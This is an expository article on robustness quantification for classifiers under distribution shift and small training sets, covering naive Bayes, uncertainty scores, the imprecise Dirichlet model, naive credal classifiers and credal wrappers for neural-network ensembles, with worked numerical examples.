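# Robustness quantification for classifiers under distribution shift and small training sets

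## Why single predictions fail when data are few or shifted

A classifier predicts which of a finite list of classes an item belongs to, given a description of the item. For example, it might classify patients as "ill" or "healthy" based on features such as age, blood pressure and the result of a scan. It learns to do this from a training set of items whose classes are already known, and most classifiers attach a probability to each class. If the training set was small, or if the patients in use differ from those in the training set, a classifier may give a probability of 95% to the wrong class with no indication that the prediction is unreliable.

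One response to this problem is robustness quantification, which measures how far one can alter the classifier's learned probabilities before a given prediction changes. The method comes from the field of imprecise probabilities, where researchers work with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

### From features to a class

Write the features of an item as a vector $f = (f_1, \dots, f_N)$ and its class as $c$. A probabilistic classifier computes $p(c \mid f)$, the probability of each class given the features, and predicts the class with the highest value. Discriminative classifiers learn these conditional probabilities directly; logistic regression and most neural networks work this way. Generative classifiers learn the joint distribution $p(c, f)$, the probability of meeting that class and those features together, and obtain the conditional probabilities by division:

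$$p(c \mid f) = \frac{p(c, f)}{p(f)}, \qquad p(f) = \sum_{c} p(c, f).$$

Since $p(f)$ is the same for every class, the class with the highest joint probability also has the highest conditional probability. A generative classifier's *learned distribution* is the joint distribution it has estimated from its training set.

Learning the joint distribution is harder than learning only the class probabilities, but it also captures how common a given set of features is, $p(f)$, which a discriminative classifier does not. A patient of a familiar type and one unlike anybody in the training set can both get a conditional probability of 0.9, but $p(f)$ differs between them. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), who introduced the term in *Robustness quantification*, consider only generative classifiers because the theory of imprecise probabilities applies to them more naturally.

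Their main test case is naive Bayes, the simplest generative classifier in common use. It assumes that the features are independent of one another once the class is known, so that the joint distribution splits into a product:

$$p(c, f) = p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(f_i \mid c).$$

Naive Bayes has far fewer numbers to estimate than a full joint table. The artificial problem on which Detavernier and De Bock test their method has three classes and four features, with 2, 3, 3 and 4 possible values. A full joint table for this problem has 216 cells and therefore 215 numbers to estimate, while naive Bayes has 26.

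Each of those numbers is a smoothed frequency. With $n$ training items, $n(c)$ of them in class $c$ and $n(c, f_i)$ of them in class $c$ with feature value $f_i$, the estimates are

$$p(c) = \frac{n(c) + \alpha}{n + \alpha K}, \qquad p(f_i \mid c) = \frac{n(c, f_i) + \alpha}{n(c) + \alpha K_i},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $K_i$ the number of values that feature $i$ can take, and $\alpha$ a small positive constant. Detavernier and De Bock choose $\alpha$ by five-fold cross-validation: they train on four fifths of the training set, test on the remaining fifth, rotate, and keep the value with the best accuracy.

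If a training set has 20 patients, 5 of them ill, and none of those 5 has a fever, the estimated probability of fever given illness is zero without smoothing. Because naive Bayes multiplies these estimates, it then gives every later patient with a fever zero probability of being ill, whatever their other features. Smoothing with $\alpha = 1$ changes the estimate to $(0+1)/(5+2)$, or about 0.14. This is more sensible, but it still rests on five people. Naive Bayes would use an estimate of 0.14 based on 5,000 people in exactly the same way, so the final probability does not show how much data the estimate rests on.

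### How the learned distribution goes wrong

The *test distribution* generates the data on which the classifier is used. A classifier whose learned distribution matched it exactly would be as accurate as possible. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) gives three reasons why the learned distribution differs from the test distribution: the model has the wrong structure, the training set is too small or unrepresentative, or the data have shifted between training and use.

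Naive Bayes illustrates the structural problem. Suppose illness and health have equal prior probability, fever is three times as common among the ill as among the healthy, and fever and chills always occur together. Observing both symptoms then provides no more evidence than observing one, so a patient with both has a 75% probability of being ill. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice, giving odds of nine to one, or a probability of 90%. More data will not correct this error. The predicted class is still correct here, which partly explains why naive Bayes often competes with more complicated classifiers on accuracy even though its probabilities are poor.

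Small samples make risk estimates for individual patients unreliable. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, simulated a population in which one predictor mattered and ten were noise, and fitted a logistic regression to samples of between 50 and 5,000 people. For nine individuals whose true risk they knew, they drew 1,000 plausible risk estimates from each fitted model. In the small samples, the estimates for a single person could cover the entire range from 0 to 1.

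Predictions for individuals can be very uncertain even when a model looks stable across a group. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, models trained on 456 patients had fairly stable calibration curves, which compare predicted risks with observed frequencies over the whole group, but the plausible risk for some individuals ranged from about 0 to about 1. Following the usual rules for choosing a sample size does not remove this uncertainty. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* considers a model for acute kidney injury, for which standard criteria recommend at least 511 participants. At that size, the expected uncertainty interval around a person's risk is 0.17 wide on average, which is large when doctors would act at a risk of 10%. With the 20,413 participants actually available, the average probability of putting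 someone on the wrong side of that threshold is only 0.022.

With flexible models, many different solutions may fit a small training set about equally well. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained logistic regressions and neural networks 100 times each. On simulated data with 500 training examples, all the model types had average accuracies between 72.4% and 73.8%, but the neural networks gave the same person noticeably different risk estimates from one training run to the next. Changing only the random seed could move those estimates about as much as drawing a new training set.

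### Kinds of shift, and how much they cost

*Distribution shift* occurs when a classifier is used on data from a different distribution than its training data. There are several kinds, depending on which part of the joint distribution changes.

- In covariate shift the mix of features changes, while the probability of each class given the features stays the same. A hospital might train a readmission model on emergency patients and then apply it to planned admissions, who differ in age, length of stay and much else.
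- In label shift the class proportions change, while the features within each class keep their distribution. A diagnostic model might move from a specialist clinic, where 30% of patients have the disease, to general practice, where 2% do, although the disease looks the same in those who have it.
- In concept shift the relation between features and class changes. If a new treatment halves the death rate, the same signs on admission no longer imply the same risk of dying.

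Real shifts usually mix these. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy such shifts take from TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new training set as part of its input and predicts without further fitting, and it is among the strongest current methods for tabular data. Given heart-disease records from Cleveland as its training set, it classified 82.4% of further Cleveland patients correctly but only 66.8% of patients from a Hungarian hospital. On images of tissue samples, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 86.4% when the hospital changed. The largest drop was on a forest-cover task, from 90.4% at elevations of 2,000 to 2,500 metres to 6.9% above 3,000 metres.

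Those are three of 14 shifts, seven of which did no clear harm. Nguyen and colleagues count a shift as harmful when accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, roughly the most that sampling noise would explain in their set-up. A large change in the features does not always cause a large loss of accuracy. In census data on income, moving from men to women changed the features a great deal but raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.4%.

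Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, found milder effects for nine models of this family on three datasets. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and report losses between 0.003 and 0.060. The largest loss occurred when data on lead in children's blood were split by household poverty. They write that every model lost performance under shift, but their summary by type of pre-training includes some small gains, so the claim is safer as a statement about the average. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, but their losses were no smaller.

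### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Even a classifier based on perfect knowledge of the test distribution would make mistakes. If 30% of patients with a particular set of features are ill, the best prediction for them is "healthy", which is wrong for 30% of them. This remaining uncertainty about the class is called *aleatoric uncertainty*, and learning cannot remove it as long as the features stay the same.

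*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that arises because the learned distribution differs from the test distribution. All the errors described above contribute to it. A better model structure or a larger training set can bring the learned distribution closer to the distribution behind the training data, but reducing the part caused by shift requires labelled data from where the classifier is used. Riley and colleagues use "epistemic" only for the effect of sampling variability, so their definition excludes shift.

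### The usual uncertainty scores

An uncertainty score is a number that estimates how uncertain a prediction is. The most direct one is the probability, according to the classifier itself, that its predicted class $\hat{c}$ is wrong:

$$u_{\max}(f) = 1 - p(\hat{c} \mid f).$$

If the learned distribution equalled the test distribution, this would be exactly the chance of an error. The margin is the gap between the two most probable classes,

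$$u_{\text{conf}}(f) = p(\hat{c} \mid f) - \max_{c \neq \hat{c}} p(c \mid f).$$

It is high when the classifier is confident, so one has to reverse its order before using it as a measure of uncertainty. Entropy takes all the classes into account:

$$u_H(f) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid f) \log_2 p(c \mid f).$$

It is zero when one class has probability 1 and greatest when all classes are equally likely.

With two classes, sorting predictions from least to most certain gives the same order under all three scores. Let $q$ be the probability of the predicted class, which is at least one half. The scores are then $1-q$, the margin $2q-1$ and the entropy $-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. As $q$ rises from one half to 1, the margin rises and $1-q$ falls. The entropy also falls, because its derivative $\log_2\frac{1-q}{q}$ is negative for $q$ above one half. Of the 14 benchmark datasets that Detavernier and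 De Bock use in their 2026 paper, 10 have two classes, and on those the three scores amount to one competitor.

With three classes, the highest probability, the margin between the top two probabilities and the entropy can rank predictions differently by certainty. For example, a prediction with probabilities 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 has a higher top probability and a larger margin than one with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. But the second has lower entropy, at 1.07 bits against 1.44, because it gives one class almost no probability.

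None of these scores separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A common attempt to do so uses an ensemble. One draws $M$ bootstrap samples, each made by sampling from the training set with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, and trains one classifier on each. (Detavernier and De Bock use $M = 10$.) If $p_i$ is the distribution learned by classifier $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average of their class probabilities, the decomposition is

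$$u_t(f) = -\sum_c \bar{p}(c \mid f)\log_2 \bar{p}(c \mid f),$$

$$u_a(f) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_c p_i(c \mid f)\log_2 p_i(c \mid f),$$

$$u_e(f) = u_t(f) - u_a(f).$$

Total uncertainty $u_t$ is the entropy of the average, the aleatoric part $u_a$ is the average of the entropies, and the epistemic part $u_e$ is what remains. (The 2025 paper prints the last difference the other way round, which would make it negative or zero; the 2026 paper has it as above.)

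Suppose every member of an ensemble assigns 50% probability to each of two classes. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of which counts as aleatoric. If half the members instead assign the first class 90% and the other half assign it 10%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit. But each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits count as epistemic uncertainty, which measures disagreement within the ensemble. Detavernier and De Bock doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty add up in this way, since any estimate of the aleatoric part relies on learned probabilities that may be wrong.

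### Why these scores cannot measure shift

Every score above depends only on the training set and the new item's features, plus some random draws in the case of the ensemble. Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 90% probability of illness, and it could be used at two hospitals. At the first, 90% of patients with these features are ill, and at the second, 40% are. The score is the same at both because the training set and features are the same, but the prediction of illness is wrong for 10% of such patients at the first hospital and 60% at the second. No other formula with the same inputs can fix this, because those inputs don't include the rate of illness among such patients at each hospital. Detavernier and De Bock (2026) point out that the problem remains even if the classifier has learned the training distribution perfectly.

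Bootstrap ensembles have the same problem. Their members all learn from resamples of one training set, and their predictions normally converge as that set grows. The epistemic score then shrinks towards zero in both hospitals, including the one where the classifier is mostly wrong, because the score reflects a shortage of data and does not detect a change in how features relate to classes.

Adjusting the probabilities beforehand has the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines this for models that classify Earth-observation images, using artificial cloud as the shift. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen so that stated confidence matches accuracy on clean images. Under heavy cloud, it barely changed one model's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat.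 An output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, so some models do handle shifted inputs better than others. A score can change when features look unfamiliar, but it cannot show whether familiar features now go with a different class.

Unlabelled data from the place of use supply part of the missing information. Nguyen and colleagues built a monitor for TabPFN and a similar network that briefly retrains the last layers to contradict the network's own predictions on a new batch, while staying correct on a reference set of labelled examples. These two goals conflict when the batch resembles the training data. When it doesn't, the network can meet both more easily, and the monitor raises an alarm. The better version of the monitor caught at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71% for the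 Hungarian heart patients. It also raised an alarm nearly every time on bank-marketing data where accuracy had dropped by only 4.4 points. According to their analysis, some false alarms are unavoidable because the loss of accuracy depends only on how much probability moves onto cases that the classifier gets wrong, and finding those cases requires labels. They leave concept shift out of scope as "undetectable without test labels".

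### Working with a set of distributions

If nobody can say how far the test distribution lies from the learned one, an alternative is to stop relying on the learned distribution alone. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. Often it is a *neighbourhood* of the learned distribution, whose size depends on one number, the radius. The neighbourhood that recurs most in this literature is *epsilon-contamination*. For a distribution $p$ and a radius $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, it contains every mixture

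$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\, p^*,$$

where $p^*$ may be any distribution at all. One can read this as a share $1-\varepsilon$ of cases following $p$ while the remainder follow some unknown rule.

Suppose a distribution over two classes gives "ill" a probability of 0.7. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the mixtures give "ill" a probability between $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ and $0.56 + 0.2 = 0.76$, so "ill" is the more probable class under every distribution in the set. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the range widens to between 0.42 and 0.82, and "healthy" is more probable under some of the distributions. A credal classifier using this larger set would return both classes. The change happens where $(1-\varepsilon) \times 0.7 = 0.5$, at $\varepsilon = 2/7$ or about 0.29, and a radius found in this way is a robustness value. Someone has to choose a credal classifier's radius before it can predict anything,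 and the right choice depends on the distance that nobody knows. Computing a robustness value avoids that choice because the radius is the output.

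## Credal classifiers: giving several classes when one is not justified

A credal classifier needs a credal set before it can return several classes. Researchers usually build this set from the training data with the imprecise Dirichlet model. Walley (1996) introduced the model in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* using the example of a closed bag of marbles whose colours are unknown. Suppose six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and we want to know the probability that the next draw is red.

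With $\alpha = 1$, the smoothing formula from the previous section gives red a probability of 2/8 if one sorts the marbles into "red" and "other", but 2/9 if one lists red, green and blue separately, even though the evidence about red marbles is the same. With the two categories "red" and "other", smoothing also gives red a probability of one half both before any draws and after drawing 100 red marbles and 100 others.

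### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Smoothing works as if one had seen some imaginary examples in addition to the real ones. Let $s$ be their number and $t_c$ the share of them that belong to class $c$. The estimated probability of class $c$ is then

$$\frac{n(c) + s\,t_c}{n+s}.$$

In Bayesian terms, $s$ and the shares $t_c$ define a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over the unknown class proportions that one adopts before seeing data. Ordinary smoothing has $s = \alpha K$ and spreads the imaginary examples evenly over the $K$ classes. Walley's model fixes $s$ but allows every possible division of the imaginary examples among the classes. The estimate is lowest when none of them belong to $c$ and highest when all of them do:

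$$\frac{n(c)}{n+s} \;\le\; p(c) \;\le\; \frac{n(c)+s}{n+s}.$$

With $s = 2$, the probability of red lies between 0 and 1 before any draws. After the six draws it lies between 1/8 and 3/8, however the other colours are grouped, and after 100 red marbles and 100 others it lies between 0.495 and 0.505. The width of the interval therefore shows how much data there is.

As Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out, each of these estimates is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior share, with weights $n$ and $s$. Dividing both weights by $n+s$ gives

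$$\frac{n(c) + s\,t_c}{n+s} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{n(c)}{n} + \varepsilon\, t_c, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{s}{n+s}.$$

The right-hand side is an epsilon-contamination of the observed frequencies, with $t$ as the arbitrary distribution that gets weight $\varepsilon$. The imprecise Dirichlet model is therefore epsilon-contamination with a radius that depends on the size of the training set. (Strictly, Walley's shares are all above zero, so the estimates approach the ends of the interval without reaching them.)

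With $s = 2$ and a training set of 6 examples of class A and 4 of class B, $\varepsilon = 2/12$, the probability of A lies between 0.50 and 0.67, and that of B lies between 0.33 and 0.50. In the limiting case where both imaginary examples belong to B, the classes tie, so A isn't strictly more probable than B in every case and a credal classifier returns both. Some authors let a class win on a tie, and their rule would return A alone. With 60 examples of A and 40 of B, $\varepsilon$ falls to 2/102. The probability of A then lies between 0.588 and 0.608 and that of B between 0.392 and 0.412, so the classifier returns only A.

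When class counts are the only evidence, A beats B if its lead is greater than $s$. With 510 examples of A and 490 of B, the model therefore returns A alone for any $s$ below 20, even though in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin one side leads by at least 20 more than half the time. The interval is not a confidence interval, because it covers only ignorance about the prior and not how far the observed frequencies may differ from the true ones by chance.

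### The naive credal classifier, step by step

Marco Zaffalon applied this idea to naive Bayes. His *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (2001) showed how to learn the classifier from data with Walley's model, using an exact procedure whose running time grows linearly with the number of features. The usual reference for the classifier itself is *The naive credal classifier* (2002).

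Suppose a training set has 20 patients, 8 ill and 12 healthy, and a new patient arrives with a fever and a cough. Of the 8 ill patients, 5 had a fever and 4 had a cough. Of the 12 healthy ones, 3 had a fever and 4 had a cough. Naive Bayes without smoothing gives the new patient a 71% probability of illness.

The credal version first replaces each estimated probability by an interval. In the form that Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier*, describe, $p(c)$ has the interval given above, and the feature probabilities have

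$$\frac{n(c,f_i)}{n(c)+s} \;\le\; p(f_i \mid c) \;\le\; \frac{n(c,f_i)+s}{n(c)+s}.$$

With $s = 2$, the probability that a patient is ill lies between 8/22 and 10/22, and the probability that a patient is healthy lies between 12/22 and 14/22. For ill patients, the probability of fever lies between 5/10 and 7/10 and the probability of cough between 4/10 and 6/10. For healthy patients, the probability of fever lies between 3/14 and 5/14 and the probability of cough between 4/14 and 6/14.

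The classifier next tests whether one class beats the other under every distribution in the set. For "ill" to beat "healthy", its lowest joint probability must exceed the highest joint probability of "healthy". The lowest for "ill" is $\frac{8}{22}\times\frac{5}{10}\times\frac{4}{10} \approx 0.073$, and the highest for "healthy" is $\frac{14}{22}\times\frac{5}{14}\times\frac{6}{14} \approx 0.097$, so "ill" does not beat "healthy". The reverse test fails by a wider margin. The classifier returns every class that no other class beats, which here means both.

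This version is more cautious than it needs to be, because it uses the same two imaginary patients twice. The lowest value for $p(\text{ill})$ assumes that both are healthy, while the lowest value for fever given illness assumes that both are ill and have no fever. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, use a prior set that excludes such contradictions. If $x$ of the $s$ imaginary examples go to the rival class $c''$ and the rest to $c'$, then $c'$ beats $c''$ when

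$$\min_{0 \le x \le s}\; \left[\frac{n(c'')+x}{n(c')+s-x}\right]^{N-1} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n(c',f_i)}{n(c'',f_i)+x} \;>\; 1.$$

The expression is the ratio of the two joint probabilities in the case least favourable to $c'$. Apart from some trivial cases, it is a convex function of the single number $x$, so a computer can find its minimum quickly. For the patient above, the ratio falls from 2.0 at $x=0$ to 1.17 at $x=2$. It stays above 1, so this version returns "ill" alone. If only 3 of the ill patients had a cough, the minimum would be 0.875 and the classifier would return both classes, although naive Bayes would still give illness a probability of 65%.

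If no ill patient in the training set had a fever, the product in the formula is zero for every $x$, so "ill" cannot beat any class for a patient with a fever. The credal classifier keeps the alternatives because the evidence to exclude them is missing, rather than smoothing the zero away. A single feature value that never occurs with a class in the training set can force it to return several classes, even when all the other features favour the same class.

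### Two rules for which classes to keep

The test above uses the *maximality* rule, which drops a class if one other class is more probable than it under every distribution in the credal set. Another rule, *E-admissibility*, keeps a class only if it is the most probable, or tied for most probable, under at least one distribution in the set.

E-admissibility and maximality can differ when there are three or more classes. Suppose one distribution gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30, another gives them 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30, and the credal set contains these two and all their mixtures. E-admissibility drops C because C is never the most probable class, since either A or B has a probability of at least 0.35 in every mixture. Maximality keeps C because neither A nor B is more probable than C under every distribution in the set. A is less probable than C under the second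 distribution, and B is less probable than C under the first.

Maximality keeps every class that E-admissibility keeps, because a class that is the most probable under some distribution can't be less probable than the same rival under all of them. The two rules agree when the model uses only class counts, because giving all the imaginary examples to C is the best case for C against every rival at once. With features, the best case can depend on the rival, so the rules can disagree.

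Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, explain that credal classifiers typically use maximality because it is easier to compute. E-admissibility is simpler to interpret, as it collects the predictions of all the distributions in the set. Under either rule, the classifier returns a single class exactly when that class is strictly the most probable under every distribution. Robustness quantification depends only on when that condition fails, so it does not require choosing between the rules.

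### Missing data and the naive credal classifier 2

Most classifiers skip missing values, which is safe only if the values are *missing at random*, meaning roughly that the chance of a value being missing does not depend on the value itself. A hospital may violate this by recording temperature only for patients who look feverish. Corani and Zaffalon's naive credal classifier 2 lets its user specify which features are missing at random. For the others, it assumes nothing about why values are missing and considers every possible way of filling them in.

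For missing values in the training set, this only requires changing the counts. When testing whether $c'$ beats $c''$, the classifier assumes that each missing value in class $c'$ differs from the new item's value and that each missing value in class $c''$ matches it. Suppose that, in the example above, one healthy patient's temperature is missing and the 3 healthy patients with a recorded fever remain. If the value is missing at random, the lowest ratio is 1.08 and the classifier returns only "ill". If the reason is unknown, that patient may have had a fever, so the count rises from 3 to 4, the lowest ratio falls to 0.97, and the classifier returns both classes. Missing values in the new item require a search over all possible values, which Corani and Zaffalon reduce to a procedure whose running time is roughly quadratic in the number of features.

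### Naive Bayes on the cases that get several classes

A credal classifier is useful only if the cases for which it returns several classes are harder to classify. Corani and Zaffalon tested this on 18 public datasets without missing values. They split each dataset into training and test halves and artificially erased values, repeating the procedure 100 times per dataset. One form of erasure removed each value with a probability of 5%. The other, selective form split the possible values of each feature into two groups, then erased 5% of the first group in the training half and 5% of the second group in the test half. They set $s = 1$ and compared the credal classifier with ordinary naive Bayes.

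The table gives averages over the datasets. The last two columns show the accuracy of naive Bayes, first where the credal classifier returned one class and then where it returned several.

| Credal classifier's assumption | Erasure | Cases given one class | Naive Bayes there | Naive Bayes on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | Random | 91.1% | 83.2% | 48.4% |
| Missing at random | Selective | 91.1% | 83.5% | 48.0% |
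| Reason unknown | Random | 33.0% | 92.2% | 74.2% |
| Reason unknown | Selective | 49.4% | 90.4% | 71.3% |

In the first two rows, only ignorance about the prior can make the classifier return several classes. It did so for about 9% of cases. Naive Bayes was right on less than half of these, compared with 83% of the others. Corani and Zaffalon report a drop in accuracy on every dataset, but the averages combine very different situations. For letter recognition, with 26 classes, accuracy fell from 77% to 22% on about 8% of cases. For spam detection it fell from 89% to 31%, but on only 0.5% of cases, and the 31% has a standard deviation of 13 points.

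The sets were also informative. On datasets with more than two classes, which had 8.8 classes on average, the sets in the first two rows contained 2.6 classes and included the true one about 84% of the time. (A classifier that always returned every class would score 100%, so grading such sets fairly needs rules that also take their size into account.)

The credal classifier does more than pick out cases where naive Bayes gives a probability near 50%, because the width of its intervals varies with the amount of data behind each prediction. If all the intervals had the same width, requiring a higher probability from naive Bayes would give the same result. Among the cases to which naive Bayes gave a probability above 90%, the credal classifier returned several classes for 1.5%. Naive Bayes was right on 54% of those and on 94% of the rest, so the credal classifier had identified cases on which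 naive Bayes was badly overconfident.

Its behaviour near 50% also depends on the data. On a heart-scan dataset with only 67 training examples, it returned both classes whenever naive Bayes gave a probability below 75%, and naive Bayes did no better than guessing on those cases. With 1,300 training examples of spam and ordinary email, it returned a single class for about 40% of the cases where naive Bayes gave a probability between 50% and 55%.

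Treating the reason for every missing value as unknown makes the classifier give a single class much less often. In the last two rows of the table, it gave one class for between a third and a half of the cases, and naive Bayes was still right on more than 70% of the other cases. On a dataset of waveforms, increasing the rate of selective erasure from 5% to 15% reduced the share of single-class answers from 54% to 1.2%. Removing redundant features raised the share to 10%, and treating the missing values in half of the remaining features as missing at random raised it to 58.5%.

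Zero counts can make this caution excessive. In a dataset about eucalyptus trees, 35 test cases lacked a value for the trees' vigour, and the classifier returned all five classes for each of them. This happened because every class had some value of vigour that never occurred with it in the training data, and the missing value might have been that one. Naive Bayes and the version that assumes values are missing at random classified the same cases accurately. When Corani and Zaffalon reduced the possible values of vigour from seven to five, the cautious version returned only the correct class for 32 of the 35 cases.

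### Narrower sets and credal trees

Moral-García and colleagues also think that the naive credal classifier returns too many classes. In their variant, they rewrite the naive Bayes formula in terms of $p(c \mid f_i)$, the probability of a class given a single feature. An ordinary imprecise Dirichlet interval for this probability has width $s/(n(f_i)+s)$, where $n(f_i)$ is the number of training examples with that feature value. They instead divide the imaginary examples among the classes in roughly the same proportions as the real ones, which multiplies the width by $s/(n+s)$. Of the 20 patients above, 8 had a fever, so with $s = 2$ the width falls from 0.2 to about 0.018.

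In experiments by Moral-García and colleagues, the variant with narrower intervals returned significantly fewer classes than the original and did about as well on the measures of correct prediction. Narrower intervals should lead to more wrong answers, since they remove some of the caution that justified the method. The result therefore suggests that some of that caution was unnecessary, at least on ordinary benchmark data.

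They also compared it with a *credal decision tree*, which Abellán and Masegosa developed. A decision tree sorts the training examples into small groups, called leaves, by one feature after another, and gives a new item the most common class in its leaf. A credal tree instead applies the imprecise Dirichlet model to the class counts in the leaf, so a leaf with 6 ill and 5 healthy patients returns both classes when $s = 2$. It does not assume that features are independent within each class. The credal tree was more accurate than the new variant but returned more classes, and overall the two were statistically equivalent. The tree also took considerably longer to run.

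### Is the choice of *s* arbitrary?

Nothing in the data determines $s$. Walley suggested 1 or 2, and Bernard describes the extremes. As $s$ approaches zero, the intervals shrink to single points, and after one red marble is drawn, the model gives probability 1 to the next one being red. When $s$ is very large, the intervals still run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the model hardly learns anything. Between these extremes, the choice of $s$ can change how many classes the classifier returns. With 6 examples of one class and 4 of another, $s = 1$ gives one class and $s = 3$ gives both.

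Defenders of the model can reply that ordinary smoothing also rests on a convention, and a less consistent one. Adding one imaginary example per class makes $s$ equal to the number of classes, so the prior gets stronger when somebody splits a class in two. Walley's model uses the same $s$ however many classes there are, and the choice of $s$ matters less as data accumulate. Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data* (2005), offer a nonparametric alternative that has no such constant and assumes nothing about the number of categories.

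One can also compute the value of $s$ at which the prediction changes. For the patient with a fever and a cough, Corani and Zaffalon's test returns only "ill" up to about $s = 2.55$ and both classes above that. People who prefer $s = 1$ or $s = 2$ can then agree on the prediction and see that it is fragile. This threshold is a robustness value, with $s$ as the radius.

Errors in the training data are a harder problem, which no choice of $s$ removes. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, extended the model to observations that may be wrong, as when a doctor records the wrong diagnosis. Suppose two draws have both come up red, and $s = 2$. The probability of red lies between 0.5 and 1 if the observations are certain to be correct, but between 0 and 1 if there is any chance, however small, of mistaking one colour for another.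 The interval remains 0 to 1 after any number of draws, provided every colour can be mistaken for every other.

This happens because Walley's set includes priors that assign almost all their probability to every marble being blue. Someone with such a prior would dismiss each red marble as a mistake, and for any finite number of draws the set contains a prior extreme enough for this. In an example with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, Piatti and colleagues plot the estimated probability of one category against its prior share. The estimate appears to stay near 0.34 over the whole range, and its rise to 1 becomes visible only for prior shares between 0.99999 and 1. Excluding the most extreme priors would therefore restore useful intervals, but the cutoff would be one more convention. In practice, users treat the recorded classes as correct, so the reported intervals do not account for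 labelling errors.

### Large training sets from the wrong place

A more serious objection is that the intervals do not account for distribution shift. The interval for a class has width $s/(n+s)$, which tends to zero as the training set grows, even if the training data come from a different distribution than the cases to be classified. In the previous section's example, 90% of patients with certain features are ill at the first hospital and 40% at the second. If the training set has 10,000 such patients from the first hospital, 9,000 of them ill, then with $s = 2$ the interval for the probability of illness is 0.8998 to 0.9000. The model therefore returns "ill" alone for these patients at both hospitals, although most of them are healthy at the second.

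Bernard states that this result assumes past and future observations are random samples from the same population. The model was designed for small samples and does not represent a change of population. The naive credal classifier offers slightly more protection, because an unfamiliar feature value has low counts even in a large training set and can lead it to return several classes. But it treats each feature separately, so an unfamiliar combination of familiar values does not have this effect. A change in how often patients with familiar features are ill does not have it either.

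Corani and Zaffalon's experiment on voting records shows both the weakness and a possible remedy. They predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from three of their votes. They erased two of these votes for some members of one party in the training set and for some members of the other party in the test set. Each erasure affected about 26% of the members. Cross-validation on the training set gave an estimated accuracy of 88.2% for naive Bayes, but its accuracy on the test set was 71.4%.

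The credal classifier built on the assumption that gaps in the data are random returned one class for every member of the test set. Its accuracy was 71.4%, the same as that of naive Bayes, so its set of priors gave no protection. The version built with no assumption about the gaps returned one class for 55.3% of members and was right on 99.2% of those. On the remaining members, naive Bayes was right only 37.1% of the time. Corani and Zaffalon designed this case to be extreme, but it shows that a credal set can protect against a shift if its builder has included that kind of change, and that this protection need not shrink as the training set grows.

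When nobody knows what kind of change to expect, a more general remedy is to keep $\varepsilon$ fixed as $n$ grows. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, this means increasing $s$ in proportion to $n$. For example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 with 10,000 patients corresponds to $s = 2{,}500$. For the patients above, this gives a probability of illness between 0.72 and 0.92, so the classifier still returns "ill" alone. It returns both classes only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. But it would then also return both classes at the first hospital, where "ill" is right for 90% of these patients. A user cannot tell from the training data which radius suits which hospital, so Detavernier and De Bock compute a radius for each prediction instead of choosing one in advance.

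## Sets of distributions in neural networks and across several data sources

The naive credal classifier gets its intervals by counting how often each feature value occurs with each class. This does not work for photographs, because two photographs almost never have the same pixels, and the parameters of a neural network, such as the 25.6 million in ResNet-50, do not correspond to counts. Researchers therefore build credal sets for neural networks in other ways. Some train several networks and use the spread of their predictions. Others collect training data from several sources and treat the data from each source as an example of what the test distribution might be.

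### From several networks to intervals

A *deep ensemble* is a group of neural networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The usual practice is to average their class probabilities. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, keep the range instead. The lowest probability that any network gives class $c$ becomes the lower bound $L(c)$, and the highest becomes the upper bound $U(c)$. The credal set contains every distribution within these bounds.

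In their example, three forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 respectively, the chance of sun at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chance of cloud at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. The bounds are then 0.1 to 0.7 for rain, 0.1 to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 to 0.7 for cloud. A credal classifier would return all three classes, since each is the most probable according to one of the forecasters. The credal wrapper instead reduces the set to a single distribution, the *intersection probability*, which goes the same share $a$ of the way from the lower to the upper bound for every class:

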